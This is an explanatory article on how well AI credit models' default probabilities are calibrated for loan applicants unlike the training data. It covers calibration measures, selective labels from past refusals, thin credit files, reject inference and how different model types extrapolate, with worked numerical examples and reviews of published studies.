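# Calibrated uncertainty in AI credit recommendations for applicants unlike the training data

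## What a calibrated default probability promises

Many lenders decide on loans with the help of a credit model, a statistical program that estimates how likely an applicant is to default, or fail to repay within a set period. The model learns from thousands or millions of past loans how the information lenders had on the day of application relates to what happened afterwards. For a new application, it estimates a default probability of, say, 5%. The lender uses this number to approve or refuse the loan, and often to set the interest rate.

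Some applicants resemble few or none of the past borrowers, for instance because the lender used to refuse people like them. These are unfamiliar applicants, or "out-of-distribution" cases in the research literature. The model still produces a default probability for them, and a 5% estimate based on no similar loans looks the same as one based on a hundred thousand. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, determines what a lender may expect of the 5%.

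### From application to recommendation

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype that follows the usual steps. Tiwari took 1,345,310 loans from Lending Club, a US online lender, and described each by 18 characteristics, such as income, loan size, the ratio of debt to income and the number of recent credit inquiries. Tiwari trained the model on loans from 2007 to 2016 and ran the final test on loans from 2018. The model is a long series of small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the application and adds a small positive or negative amount to a running total, which a fixed curve converts to a number between 0 and 1. Tiwari then fitted a second curve to bring this raw number closer to the default rates in the data. An applicant whose corrected probability is 0.23 or higher counts as a predicted default, and a human reviewer makes the decision.

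Lenders usually base the cutoff on expected profit. Suppose a lender earns $100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $900 on one that defaults. If p is the probability of default, the lender breaks even where p × 900 = (1 − p) × 100, which gives p = 10%, so it should refuse anyone above that. The calculation works only if borrowers with a predicted probability of 10% default 10% of the time. If they default 20% of the time, the lender loses an average of $100 per loan.

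### Two measures of calibration

A model is calibrated if, among the applicants to whom it gives a score p, a share p defaults:

P(default | score = p) = p

The vertical bar means "among applicants with", and the equation has to hold for every score the model gives. Few applicants share the same score, so analysts check the equation on bands of scores.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where default counts as 1 and repayment as 0. Suppose four loans have predicted default probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and only the last defaults. The squared gaps are 0.0025, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, and their average is 0.103. Lower is better, but even a model that predicts the true default probability q has an expected score of q(1 − q) rather than zero. This peaks at 1/4 when q is 50%, so a book of loans with default probabilities near 50%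 gets a worse expected score than a book of more predictable loans, even if the model is exactly right about both. The penalty for a wrong probability is small by comparison. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows that a prediction ten percentage points from the true probability adds only 0.01 on average.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. The analyst sorts the loans into bands by score, takes the gap between average score and observed default rate in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of loans. Suppose 800 loans have an average score of 5% and 56 of them default (7%), while 200 loans average 20% and 30 of them default (15%). The gaps are 2 and 5 percentage points, and the ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.026.

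A model that gives every applicant the average default rate has a perfect ECE of zero, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on models that grade the reasoning of language models, points out. Everyone falls in one band, where the predicted and actual default rates match, but the model is useless for choosing between applicants. Tiwari's second curve cut the ECE on the 2018 loans from 0.286 to 0.059 and the Brier score from 0.216 to 0.127. Of those loans, 15.75% defaulted, and predicting 15.75% for every loan would have given a Brier score of 0.1575 × 0.8425, or 0.133, so most of the improvement in the Brier score came from getting the overall default rate right.

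The constant forecast cannot rank applicants by risk. Ranking ability is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly drawn defaulter has a higher score than a randomly drawn repayer. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score of a calibrated model leaves it unchanged, even though every probability is now half what it should be. The Brier score would change, because, as *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) notes, it is sensitive to the level of the probabilities as well as their order.

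Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, found that credit models could rank later borrowers as well as earlier ones and still misstate their default probabilities. They trained three kinds of model on Lending Club loans from 2013 and applied them to loans from 2016. All three ranked the later borrowers at least as well as the earlier ones, with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.66. But the default rate in the data had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) on the later loans was between 0.07 and 0.08. Shifting all scores by the same amount on the log-odds scale removed 64% to 93% of that error. This correction serves only as a diagnosis, because it used the 2016 outcomes, which no lender has when it decides. It also doesn't show why the default rate rose. The public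 data leave out loans that were still running, so the increase may reflect riskier borrowers, a skewed selection of later loans, or both.

### A thousand applicants at 5%

Now take 1,000 applicants whom a model scores at 5%. Within the period 50 of them default, so the equation holds exactly. Split them by whether the training data contain many similar borrowers:

| Group | Applicants | Defaults expected at 5% | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
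|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 950 | 47.5 | 40 | 4.2% |
| Unfamiliar | 50 | 2.5 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 5% |

The score is calibrated overall but understates the unfamiliar group's default rate by a factor of four. The errors cancel because the familiar group has 7.5 fewer defaults than expected and the unfamiliar group has 7.5 more. The lender, which gains $100 on each repaid loan and loses $900 on each default, would approve all 1,000 applicants, earn $50,000, and have no reason to notice that it lost $5,000 on the unfamiliar fifty. The Brier score hardly reveals the problem, since it would fall only from 0.0475 to 0.0463 if the model gave each group its true default rate.

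Calibration is a property of a group, so a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it names the group. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) uses about the widest possible group, a whole dataset. It plots the mean predicted probability against the observed default rate, with one point for each of 14 credit datasets. The thousand applicants above would show no bias on such a chart. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also computes the ECE within each subgroup and reports the worst, because a small subgroup can add little to the total even when its own calibration error is large. For the thousand applicants, the worst subgroup ECE would be 0.15, while the overall ECE would be zero. The paper's tests include 30,000 credit-card customers in 15 groups, built from sex, education, marital status and age. Grouping people by how familiar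 they are to the model is a different division, and someone has to choose it before the error becomes visible.

Errors of this kind occur in lending. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online platform. The platform withheld its risk score, so they built one from the same inputs. Its predictions matched the observed default rates of White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Such errors can have causes other than scarce data. Coots and colleagues suggest that the inputs the law permits may miss factors relevant to repayment, such as help from family and friends, though they say the exact source is hard to identify.

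A sparse credit record does not always lead to poor calibration. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.028 for thin-file borrowers, whose records are too short or sparse for a conventional score, against 0.024 for all borrowers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Thin-file borrowers made up a third of the test set, and if they were as common in the training data, the model had plenty of them to learn from. Also, only 2.4% of them had the outcome that the model predicts, so the average error of 2.8 percentage points is larger than the rate being predicted.

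Observed outcomes can't verify a single applicant's default probability, because one person either repays or defaults, which leaves no frequency to compare with the score. Small groups give only imprecise estimates, since 10 defaults among 50 people are compatible with true rates from roughly 11% to 33%. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) avoids this problem by constructing its cases. It gives models a credit memo that reveals only part of what determines the outcome. Because the whole process is known, so is the exact chance of default given the memo, which is 12.3% in one example. For real loans, that exact chance is unknown.

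### Two applicants at 10%

Suppose a model gives two applicants the same 10% probability of default. The training data contain 4,000 loans similar to the first applicant's, of which 400 defaulted, but only three similar to the second's. The default rate among three loans can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the second applicant's 10% must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the average of all borrowers or from a trend extended from borrowers unlike her. Even if half of all borrowers like her default, a group of three would all repay one time in eight.

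The uncertainty about the first applicant is nearly all data noise (aleatoric uncertainty), because similar people repay differently, and another 4,000 loans would not reveal which one in ten will default. The second applicant has data noise too, but also model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty), which comes from having too little relevant training data and could be reduced by adding more. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares how physicists and machine-learning researchers use the terms, makes the same distinction. The lender would learn almost nothing about the second applicant from a million more loans to people like the first.

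The division between data noise and model uncertainty depends on the choice of inputs. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of adding a second feature that separates two overlapping classes. This reduces data noise but raises model uncertainty, because the cases are now scattered over a larger space with more empty regions. Similarly, if a lender divides the 4,000 loans by ten occupations and ten regions, the default rates in the hundred cells may differ usefully, but each rate is based on only about 40 loans. Some critics object to the distinction itself. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in how researchers use the two terms, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that defining epistemic uncertainty as what more data would reduce is inconsistent with the standard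 way of measuring it. These objections matter when someone wants to split total uncertainty into two exact amounts, but they matter less when a lender wants to know how many relevant outcomes an estimate is based on.

The score itself does not answer that question, and neither does any quantity calculated from the score alone. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, a legal study of AI-assisted decisions, measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy:

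H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model gives one outcome a probability of 100%, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 50%. Both applicants at 10% get the same value, 0.47. The fifty unfamiliar applicants at 5% get 0.29, so a rule that flags high entropy would miss them. The same rule would flag an applicant whose 50% score is based on 5,000 similar loans, half of which defaulted, even though that score is very well supported. High entropy means that the outcome is hard to predict, but it doesn't show whether the probability itself may be wrong because it is poorly supported.

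Closeness to the cutoff is also distinct from entropy. In the credit example of Sargeant and colleagues, the model chooses the likelier outcome, so the cutoff between approval and refusal is 50%, and high entropy also marks the people whose result a small error would flip. With a cutoff of 10%, or Tiwari's 23%, those people are the ones with default probabilities near that cutoff, where entropy is lower.

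### When the applicants change

Suppose a lender that has mostly served salaried employees starts lending to freelancers. If freelancers with given characteristics default as often as before and only their number has grown, the lender faces covariate shift, in which the mix of applicants changes but the link between characteristics and default stays the same. If a recession then makes the same characteristics riskier, that link has changed, which the literature calls concept shift or concept drift. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) uses this distinction to check credit models. When a model separates defaulters from repayers less well than it used to, the analyst tests whether a changed composition explains the drop, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes only the remainder to the model.

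The standard remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the past loans. If freelancers were 2% of past borrowers and are 20% of applicants, each past freelancer counts ten times as much. But if only thirty past loans went to freelancers, the estimate still rests on thirty loans, and if none did, there is nothing to reweight. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a short proof that no learning method can make up for this missing data. Two possible worlds can agree on every kind of borrower in the training data, while all freelancers repay in one and default in the other. Both worlds produce the same data, so a learning method cannot tell them apart, and whatever it predicts for freelancers will be wrong in at least one. Without past freelancers, the two kinds of shift also cannot be distinguished, because there is no old link to compare with the new one. *General Quantification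 of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that a change in the link is ill-defined where old and new cases do not overlap.

Models can still estimate default risk when no past borrower matches the applicant exactly, because people with similar characteristics tend to repay at similar rates. The repayment records of similar borrowers therefore provide some evidence for the score. This relies on an assumption about borrowers that becomes weaker the more the applicant differs from them.

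For the same reason, there is no clear line between familiar and unfamiliar applicants. With 18 characteristics, almost every applicant shares some with past borrowers but matches none of them exactly. Some applicants have thousands of near matches, some have forty or three, and some have none. Others have characteristics that are each common but rarely occur together, such as a high income and a four-month-old credit record. The same person may also be unfamiliar to one lender's model but familiar to another's, which learned from different loans. Anyone who wants a list of unfamiliar applicants has to decide which characteristics count towards similarity and how few matches are too few.

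## Why lending data leave some applicants out

A lender finds out whether someone repays only after lending them money. Its repayment records therefore cover the people it approved, and a model trained on those records has little information about the kinds of applicant the lender used to refuse. Applicants can also be unfamiliar to the model because they have almost no credit history, because they want a type of loan the lender has never offered, or because a recession has made years of repayment records a poor guide to the next year.

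### Past refusals

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for data like this, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. To measure how far approved borrowers differ from all applicants, a lender has to make some loans it would normally refuse. Monedo, an online lender, did this in Spain by approving 1,967 applications for small loans at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compared these loans with 39,579 that Monedo had approved in the ordinary way. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on payments on 66% of the random loans and 39% of the ordinary ones.

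Monedo normally approved 20% to 40% of applications, which makes it possible to estimate how the refused applicants would have done. If the random loans represent all applicants, and r is the default rate the refused ones would have had, then at an approval rate of 20%:

0.2 × 39% + 0.8 × r = 66%

This gives r = 73%, and the same calculation with an approval rate of 40% gives r = 84%. The refused applicants were much riskier as a group, but between 16% and 27% of them would have repaid.

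A model trained only on approved loans can still be right about refused applicants if the lender decided using nothing but the characteristics in the model. Applicants with the same characteristics then default at the same rate, whether or not they got the loan:

P(default | characteristics, refused) = P(default | characteristics, approved)

Refused applicants' repayment outcomes are "missing at random" if approval depends only on characteristics in the model. This condition fails when staff act on other information. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of applicants with a County Court Judgment, a British court order to pay a debt, whom staff may refuse even when the model favours them. Suppose 100 applicants look identical to the model, but 20 have a judgment. Staff refuse those 20, of whom 30% would default, and approve the other 80, of whom 5% do. The model learns a default probability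 of 5%, while the true rate for all 100 is 10%. This does no harm as long as staff keep refusing people with judgments. If the lender automates the decision and drops the manual check, the default rate on these loans rises from 5% to 10%.

Even when the equation holds, a strict cutoff can leave whole types of applicant with no approved loans. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that uses a model to approve applicants, retrains it on the resulting loans and repeats the cycle 500 times. On one characteristic, no approved borrower had a value between −3 and 1, although the most common value among all applicants lay in that range. The model can only make predictions for applicants in that range by extending a pattern learnt from others. It also underestimated default probabilities for new applicants, compared with a second model trained on all applicants' outcomes, which are available only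 in a simulation.

### Thin files

Most lenders require a credit score, and a score requires a credit record. FICO scores need an account at least six months old and an account reported within the past six months. The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) estimates that about 32 million US adults, or one in eight, have no conventional score. About 7 million have no credit record, and about 25 million have a thin file, meaning too little credit history to score.

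These counts are for December 2020, according to AFSA's *CFPB & Credit Invisibles* (2025), a summary by a US lenders' trade association. They follow a correction by the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, whose widely cited 2015 report had roughly doubled the true number of adults without any credit record. Most of the people miscounted had a record that was too short or too old to score. A conventional model has no inputs for someone without a record, so the gap is obvious, but if an applicant's only account is a three-month-old credit card, a lender's own model may turn those few inputs into a default probability that looks like any other.

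Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default after a mortgage application for groups that more often have sparse credit records. They linked the credit records of 50 million US consumers to property deeds, data on mortgage lenders and a marketing database to identify minority and low-income applicants. Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so they looked at whether those applicants defaulted on other loans, such as a car loan. Among approved applicants, default on other loans was highly correlated with default on the mortgage.

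The credit score's AUC, which measures how well it ranks applicants by risk, was 7% lower for minority applicants and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for the rest. Blattner and Nelson also built a statistical model of how lenders decide, in which a credit score is the applicant's true risk plus random noise. They estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. The model's estimates imply AUC gaps of 5% for minority applicants and 10% for low-income applicants, close to the measured 7% and 9%.

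A noisy score can still lead to calibrated probabilities, provided that the lender lets it move the estimate less. If risk and noise both follow a normal distribution, as Blattner and Nelson assume, the best estimate of an applicant's risk lies a fraction w of the way from the group's average to the applicant's score:

w = variance of true risk / (variance of true risk + variance of noise)

Suppose true risk varies equally in both groups, and that for non-minority applicants the noise has the same variance as the risk. Then w, the fraction of a score's distance from the group average that the lender should count, is 1/2. For minority applicants, noise with a standard deviation 2.2 times as large has a variance 4.84 times as large, so w drops to 1/5.84, or 0.17. If an applicant scores 10 points better than her group's average, the lender should count 5 of those points if she is a non-minority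 applicant and 1.7 if she is a minority applicant. A lender that uses 1/2 for everyone will be overconfident about minority applicants with very good or very bad scores. Using the right fraction for each group makes the estimates calibrated, but those for minority applicants will all lie close to their group's average, so the safest among them will be hard to tell from the rest.

Blattner and Nelson tested whether credit scores are noisier for smaller groups because the model is fitted mainly to the majority. They tried fitting a separate model for each group and giving the smaller groups more weight in training. Neither narrowed the gap in noise much, whether they used simple models or machine-learning models with hundreds of inputs. Differences in the content of the credit records explained about half of the gap. That content includes past defaults and the variety of loan types as well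 as how thin the file is, so thin files alone account for at most about half the gap. The rest is concentrated among people with no recorded default, and Blattner and Nelson think it reflects differences in how defaults get reported and in how predictable default is to begin with.

Refusals also help keep credit files thin, because someone who gets no loan builds no repayment history to show in the next application. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, giving all groups equally precise scores would cut the disparity in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people who would have been efficient to lend to all along.

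### New products and economic shocks

Lenders can try to make up for a thin credit file with other information. The Federal Reserve favours bank account data, such as overdrafts, average balances and the size of regular deposits, which resemble parts of a conventional credit score. But if a lender didn't collect these data for its older loans, it cannot use those loans to learn how the data relate to default.

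Lenders also lack repayment data when they launch a new product. According to the Federal Reserve, banks have begun to automate decisions on loans of $1,000 or less, which used to cost too much to assess by hand. A $500 loan repaid in three instalments at 36% a year brings in $30.30 in interest. If defaulters repay nothing, the bank breaks even at a default probability of 30.30 / 530.30, or 5.7%, before any running costs. A bank entering this market could start with a model trained on its credit-card customers, but it would have to assume that the same characteristics carry the same risk for a small emergency loan. If the model estimates a 5% default rate and the true rate is 8%, an expected profit of about $4 a loan becomes a loss of about $12. The bank can check the model against its own data only after the first loans have fallen due. A lender that moves into a new country or starts serving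 a new trade has to make a similar assumption.

When the economy changes, past loans can become weak evidence even about applicants who resemble past borrowers. Ten thousand loans made to restaurant workers in years of growth are good evidence of how such workers repay in those years, but weak evidence of how they repay when restaurants close. Counting similar past borrowers would then overstate the evidence behind a score. The Federal Reserve warns that many models built on alternative data have not yet been through a full business cycle.

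The Covid-19 pandemic showed how AI scoring can affect lending in a sudden downturn. In *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025) matched Italian banks' investments in AI for credit scoring with records of their loans to firms in the year before and the year after the outbreak. Banks usually cushion long-standing business customers in a crisis, which Ruzzier (2025) describes as insurance in conference slides on the paper. Investment in AI weakened this cushioning effect on the supply of credit and on the firms' investment and employment.

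One possible reason is that a close relationship gives a bank soft information about a firm, whereas AI works on data that the bank can verify and codify. *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* also draws this contrast. The study measured how much credit firms received, not whether AI scores misjudged their risk. But if scoring tools affect who gets credit in a crisis, they also affect whose repayment the bank observes, and later models will learn about the crisis from those firms.

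### Guessing the missing outcomes

Reject inference means guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid and adding those guesses to the training data. The crudest version labels every refused applicant as a defaulter. Another version, called parcelling, sorts refused applicants into bands by score and assigns defaults within each band at a rate the lender chooses. That rate is usually higher than the default rate among approved borrowers with similar scores.

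Kozodoi and colleagues compared nine corrections for missing outcomes, most of them forms of reject inference, with simply ignoring refused applicants. They tested all the resulting models on Monedo's random loans. Only four of the nine corrections beat ignoring refused applicants on average across four performance measures. Labelling every refused applicant a defaulter did worst, with a Brier score of 0.235 against 0.182 for ignoring them. Its probabilities were worse than a constant forecast of 66% for everyone, which would have scored 0.66 × 0.34, or 0.224.

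The study's own method, bias-aware self-learning, produced the best results. It first discards the refused applicants who differ most from approved borrowers, because their outcomes are too hard to guess, and those who differ least, because they would add little. A simple model trained on approved loans then scores a random sample of the remaining applicants. The method labels only those with the highest and lowest scores, and it assigns more defaults than repayments because refused applicants are riskier on average. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats until performance stops improving.

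The method raised the AUC on the random loans from 0.798 to 0.817 and lowered the Brier score from 0.182 to 0.176. Among the 20% to 40% of applicants the model ranked safest, the default rate fell from 23.9% to 22.1%. In the simulation, where the true outcomes of refused applicants are known, the method recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to missing data. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that reject inference has only modest potential.

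The discarding step contributed most to the gain, which suggests that guesses help mainly with refused applicants who are not too different from approved ones. The model extrapolates each guess from what it learnt about approved borrowers, and wrong guesses feed into the next round of training. Hidden reasons for refusal are another problem. An older technique, the Heckman model, allows for them by estimating the approval decision and the default risk together. In the simulation, it outperformed self-learning when staff had overridden more than about a fifth of the model's decisions, but it did badly when they had overridden few.

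### Testing probabilities without repayment records

Missing outcomes do more damage when a lender tests a model than when it trains one. A test on approved loans checks calibration only among people like those the lender already approves. In the simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, such a test predicted a 1.4% default rate among applicants the model would accept, but the actual rate among new applicants was 21%.

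Their remedy, Bayesian evaluation, includes the refused applicants in the test. Each refused applicant gets a provisional default probability, usually the score from the lender's existing model. A computer then draws an outcome for each one, so that an applicant at 30% defaults in about three draws out of ten. It calculates the performance measure for approved and refused applicants together, then repeats the process with new draws until the average result stabilizes. The procedure works with any performance measure, including calibration error.

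On Monedo's data, the typical error in predicting a model's performance on the random loans fell from 0.123 to 0.011 for AUC, from 0.031 to 0.007 for the Brier score, and from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points for the default rate among accepted applicants.

Better testing can raise profits because it helps a lender choose how many applicants to approve. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that Bayesian evaluation raises profit by $29.27 per loan, which they describe as an improvement of about 8%, and that their reject inference raises it by $2.97. Both figures are based on an assumed average loan of $375, interest of 17.33%, and a loss of half the debt on default. On these terms, a lender breaks even at a default probability of about 30%, and the lender will approve too many applicants if a test makes them look safer than they are.

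The 8% seems to measure extra return on the money lent rather than growth in profit, since it matches $29.27 as a share of a $375 loan. It is also hard to reconcile with another figure in the same paper, a maximum gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 a loan. By either figure, better testing was worth more than reject inference.

Bayesian evaluation cannot reveal a calibration error that a new model shares with the old model, which supplies the provisional probabilities. Suppose both models give 300 refused applicants an average default probability of 30%. The simulated outcomes will contain about 90 defaults, so the new model will look perfectly calibrated even if 180 of the applicants would really have defaulted. Kozodoi and colleagues found that even badly distorted provisional probabilities gave a better forecast of performance than leaving refused applicants out. That is a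 good reason for a lender to use the method, but the forecast still depends on the old model's estimates for people whose repayment nobody has observed.

Breaking this circle requires evidence from outside the model. Blattner and Nelson used data on car loans and other debts, but such data can't cover people who have no other debts, including many with thin files. They also used US bank examinations. Regulators periodically examine how well banks serve their local communities, and banks approve more mortgages in the affected areas shortly before an examination. Lenders can learn from these additional borrowers how people just below the usual standard repay, but not how those far below it would. Random approvals like Monedo's provide evidence about everyone, but they lead to more defaults.

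Without such evidence, an analyst can still work out a range. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, start from an explicit limit on how much riskier or safer people without a loan might be than borrowers with the same characteristics. Take all applicants with a given set of characteristics. Let a be the share who received a loan, m the default rate among them, and d the unknown difference in default rate between those without a loan and those with one. Then:

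true default rate = m + (1 − a) × d

Suppose 60% of a group of applicants received loans and 8% of those borrowers defaulted. If the default rate among the refused applicants would have been 0 to 10 percentage points higher, the true rate for the whole group is between 8% and 12%. A predicted default probability of 10% for this group is compatible with the evidence, but 5% is too low. The range widens as approvals become rarer. Under the same assumption, it spans 1 percentage point if 90% received loans and 9 points if 10% did. If nobody received a loan, there is no observed default rate to start from and the method doesn't apply. Rambachan and colleagues therefore require that every type of applicant had some chance of getting a loan. The most unfamiliar applicants don't meet this requirement, so lending data can't narrow the range of possible default rates for them.

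The result also depends on the limits chosen for d. The analyst can base these on repayment on other loans, or on chance differences in how strict the decision makers were. If neither is available, the analyst can try several limits and see when a conclusion changes. Rambachan and colleagues did this with personal loan applications to a large Australian bank, and found that different limits sizeably changed who counted as high or low risk.

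Rambachan and colleagues also found that a credit score has a smaller mean squared error for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones, if people without a loan are no riskier than similar borrowers. They then calculated the breakdown level, which is how large the hidden difference in risk between these two groups would have to be for the gap in accuracy to disappear. The comparison between income groups is fairly reliable if that level is implausibly large, and unreliable if it is very small. Deciding what is plausible requires knowing how the bank made its decisions and why some applicants turned down its offers.

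### When a model agrees with past refusals

A simpler check is to score applicants who were refused in the past and see whether the model would also refuse them. *AI-BAAM* (Ng, Chu and colleagues, 2025) did this for small businesses in Malaysia, which often have little credit history. The model was trained on application forms and six months of bank statements from 366 loan applicants, 56 of whom had defaulted. On another 245 applicants it reached an AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.647 for a model that used only the forms. It then scored 264 applicants refused by the consulting firm that supplied the data, and rated 256 of them high risk, 8 medium risk and none low risk. Ng and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model works for refused applicants and that lenders can extend it to new groups with little credit history.

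The conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody knows whether the 264 would have repaid. Suppose the model's default probabilities for them average 60%, which implies about 160 defaults. The model would have assigned the same risk levels whether 60 or 240 of them would have defaulted. The result shows that the model and the firm tend to agree, but their agreement is weak evidence if both relied on the same applications and bank statements. If both treat irregular deposits as a warning sign, the firm will refuse a seasonal business that always repays, and the model will rate it high-risk. At Monedo, by the calculation above, about a sixth to a quarter of refused applicants would have repaid.

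The evidence on calibration is limited even for the applicants the firm approved. The 245 test cases include only 37 defaults, and a good AUC is no evidence that the predicted probabilities match actual default rates. Repayment records for a few dozen refused businesses would have been more informative than scores for all 264. If 50 of them had received loans and 10 had defaulted, an average predicted default probability of 60% would clearly have been too high.

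## What models predict for unfamiliar applicants, and what their own uncertainty shows

An unfamiliar applicant's predicted probability of default depends heavily on the type of model, because different models can fit the training data and still extrapolate differently. Lenders can look for unfamiliar applicants by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ. This works only if the models disagree where data are missing, and models of the same type may agree closely there.

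### Twelve missed payments

Suppose none of a lender's past borrowers had missed more than four payments before applying, and the default rate rose with each missed payment. The lender fits a logistic model, which assumes that every missed payment adds the same amount to the log-odds of default, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

log-odds = −3 + 0.5 × missed payments

It also trains a boosted-tree model, the type Tiwari used, on the same loans. The two models agree about everyone the data cover and diverge beyond that:

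| Missed payments | Logistic model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% |
| 4 (highest in the data) | 27% | 27% |
| 8 | 73% | 27% |
| 12 | 95% | 27% |

The logistic model extends its straight line, so at 12 missed payments the log-odds are 3 and the default probability is 95%. Trees can't extend a trend this way. No past borrower had missed more than four payments, so the training data gives no reason to place a yes-or-no test between 4 and 12. An applicant with 12 missed payments therefore gets the same test results as one with 4, and about the same score.

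These loans provide no evidence for either number. General knowledge about borrowers may make the 95% seem more sensible. A lender with a 10% cutoff would refuse the applicant under both models. A lender that breaks even at about 30%, like Monedo on the terms assumed earlier, would refuse the applicant under the logistic model and approve them under the trees.

Extending the line is riskier for characteristics that lower the default probability. Suppose the log-odds of default fall by 0.3 for every extra $1,000 of monthly income and reach −3, a default probability of 4.7%, at $10,000, the highest income in the data. At $20,000, the logistic model predicts log-odds of −6, a default probability of 0.25%, while the trees still predict 4.7%. A lender that used the logistic model to set rates would offer this applicant one of its lowest, although it has never lent to anyone with such an income.

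### Neural networks and pretrained models

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, each of which outputs zero below some threshold and rises in a straight line above it. Adding up these units gives a curve made of straight pieces. The curve can bend wherever there are borrowers to fit, but after its last bend it continues in a straight line, as the logistic model does. The slope of that last piece may depend on very few borrowers. If the slope is 0.5 per missed payment, the log-odds of default rise from −1 at four missed payments to 3 at 12, and the applicant with 12 gets a predicted default risk of 95%. If a few borrowers with four missed payments happened to repay and the slope is −0.5 instead, the log-odds fall from −1 to −5, and the same applicant gets 0.7%.

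Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a general version of this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. If all the values in almost any input are multiplied by a growing factor, the network's confidence in one outcome approaches 100%. The proof assumes that the log-odds are not flat in the outermost region and that inputs can grow without limit. It doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, or to yes-or-no characteristics on a loan application. Income and debt have no fixed upper limit, though a lender can cap them before scoring.

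Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a network, does not solve the problem. It divides all log-odds by the same number, so log-odds that keep rising in a straight line still eventually reach any level of confidence. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose units respond to how close an input is to the training examples. Far from all examples, these units' outputs approach zero, so the network gives every outcome roughly the same probability. Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to give every class equal probability on images of random noise, which lowered the networks' confidence on noise and on many unrelated images.

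If a model assigns equal probabilities to repayment and default for unfamiliar applicants, it gives each a 50% probability of default, which is no better supported than 95%. A lender that refuses applicants above a 10% cutoff would automatically turn them all away unless it treated 50% as a warning rather than an estimate.

Pretrained tabular models, such as TabPFN, are a more recent option. TabPFN learned from millions of artificial datasets how inputs tend to relate to outcomes. A lender supplies its past loans together with the new application, and TabPFN returns a default probability without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* compared 33 methods on 14 credit datasets, and the newest pretrained models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, did best on average. Their lead was largest when there were few loans or few defaults, which should interest a lender entering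 a new market. But the study used cross-validation, which draws test borrowers from the same dataset as training borrowers, so it did not test the models on unfamiliar applicants.

*TabularMath* (2026) tested extrapolation using tables generated from 100 families of school maths problems. Beyond the range of the training data, TabPFN v2.5 followed the trend, with a median R² of 0.76, where 1 is a perfect fit. Tree ensembles could not predict anything above the highest answer in training. But only 7.8% of TabPFN's answers beyond that range were correct, about 32 percentage points fewer than on a random selection of problems. Extrapolation may be harder in credit, because the link between missed payments and default may not hold at every scale as a rule of arithmetic does.

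Pretrained models also lose accuracy on real credit data when borrowers differ from those in the training data. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of these models on home-equity credit lines, with 2,220 training cases. The AUC was between 0.70 and 0.74 for similar borrowers, and lower for all nine models on 6,914 borrowers from a group with a substantially different default rate. AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers, and Loza and colleagues report no measure of calibration. Their conclusion that pretraining on real data adds no robustness is also doubtful, since they count TabFM as trained on real data but describe its training data as synthetic.

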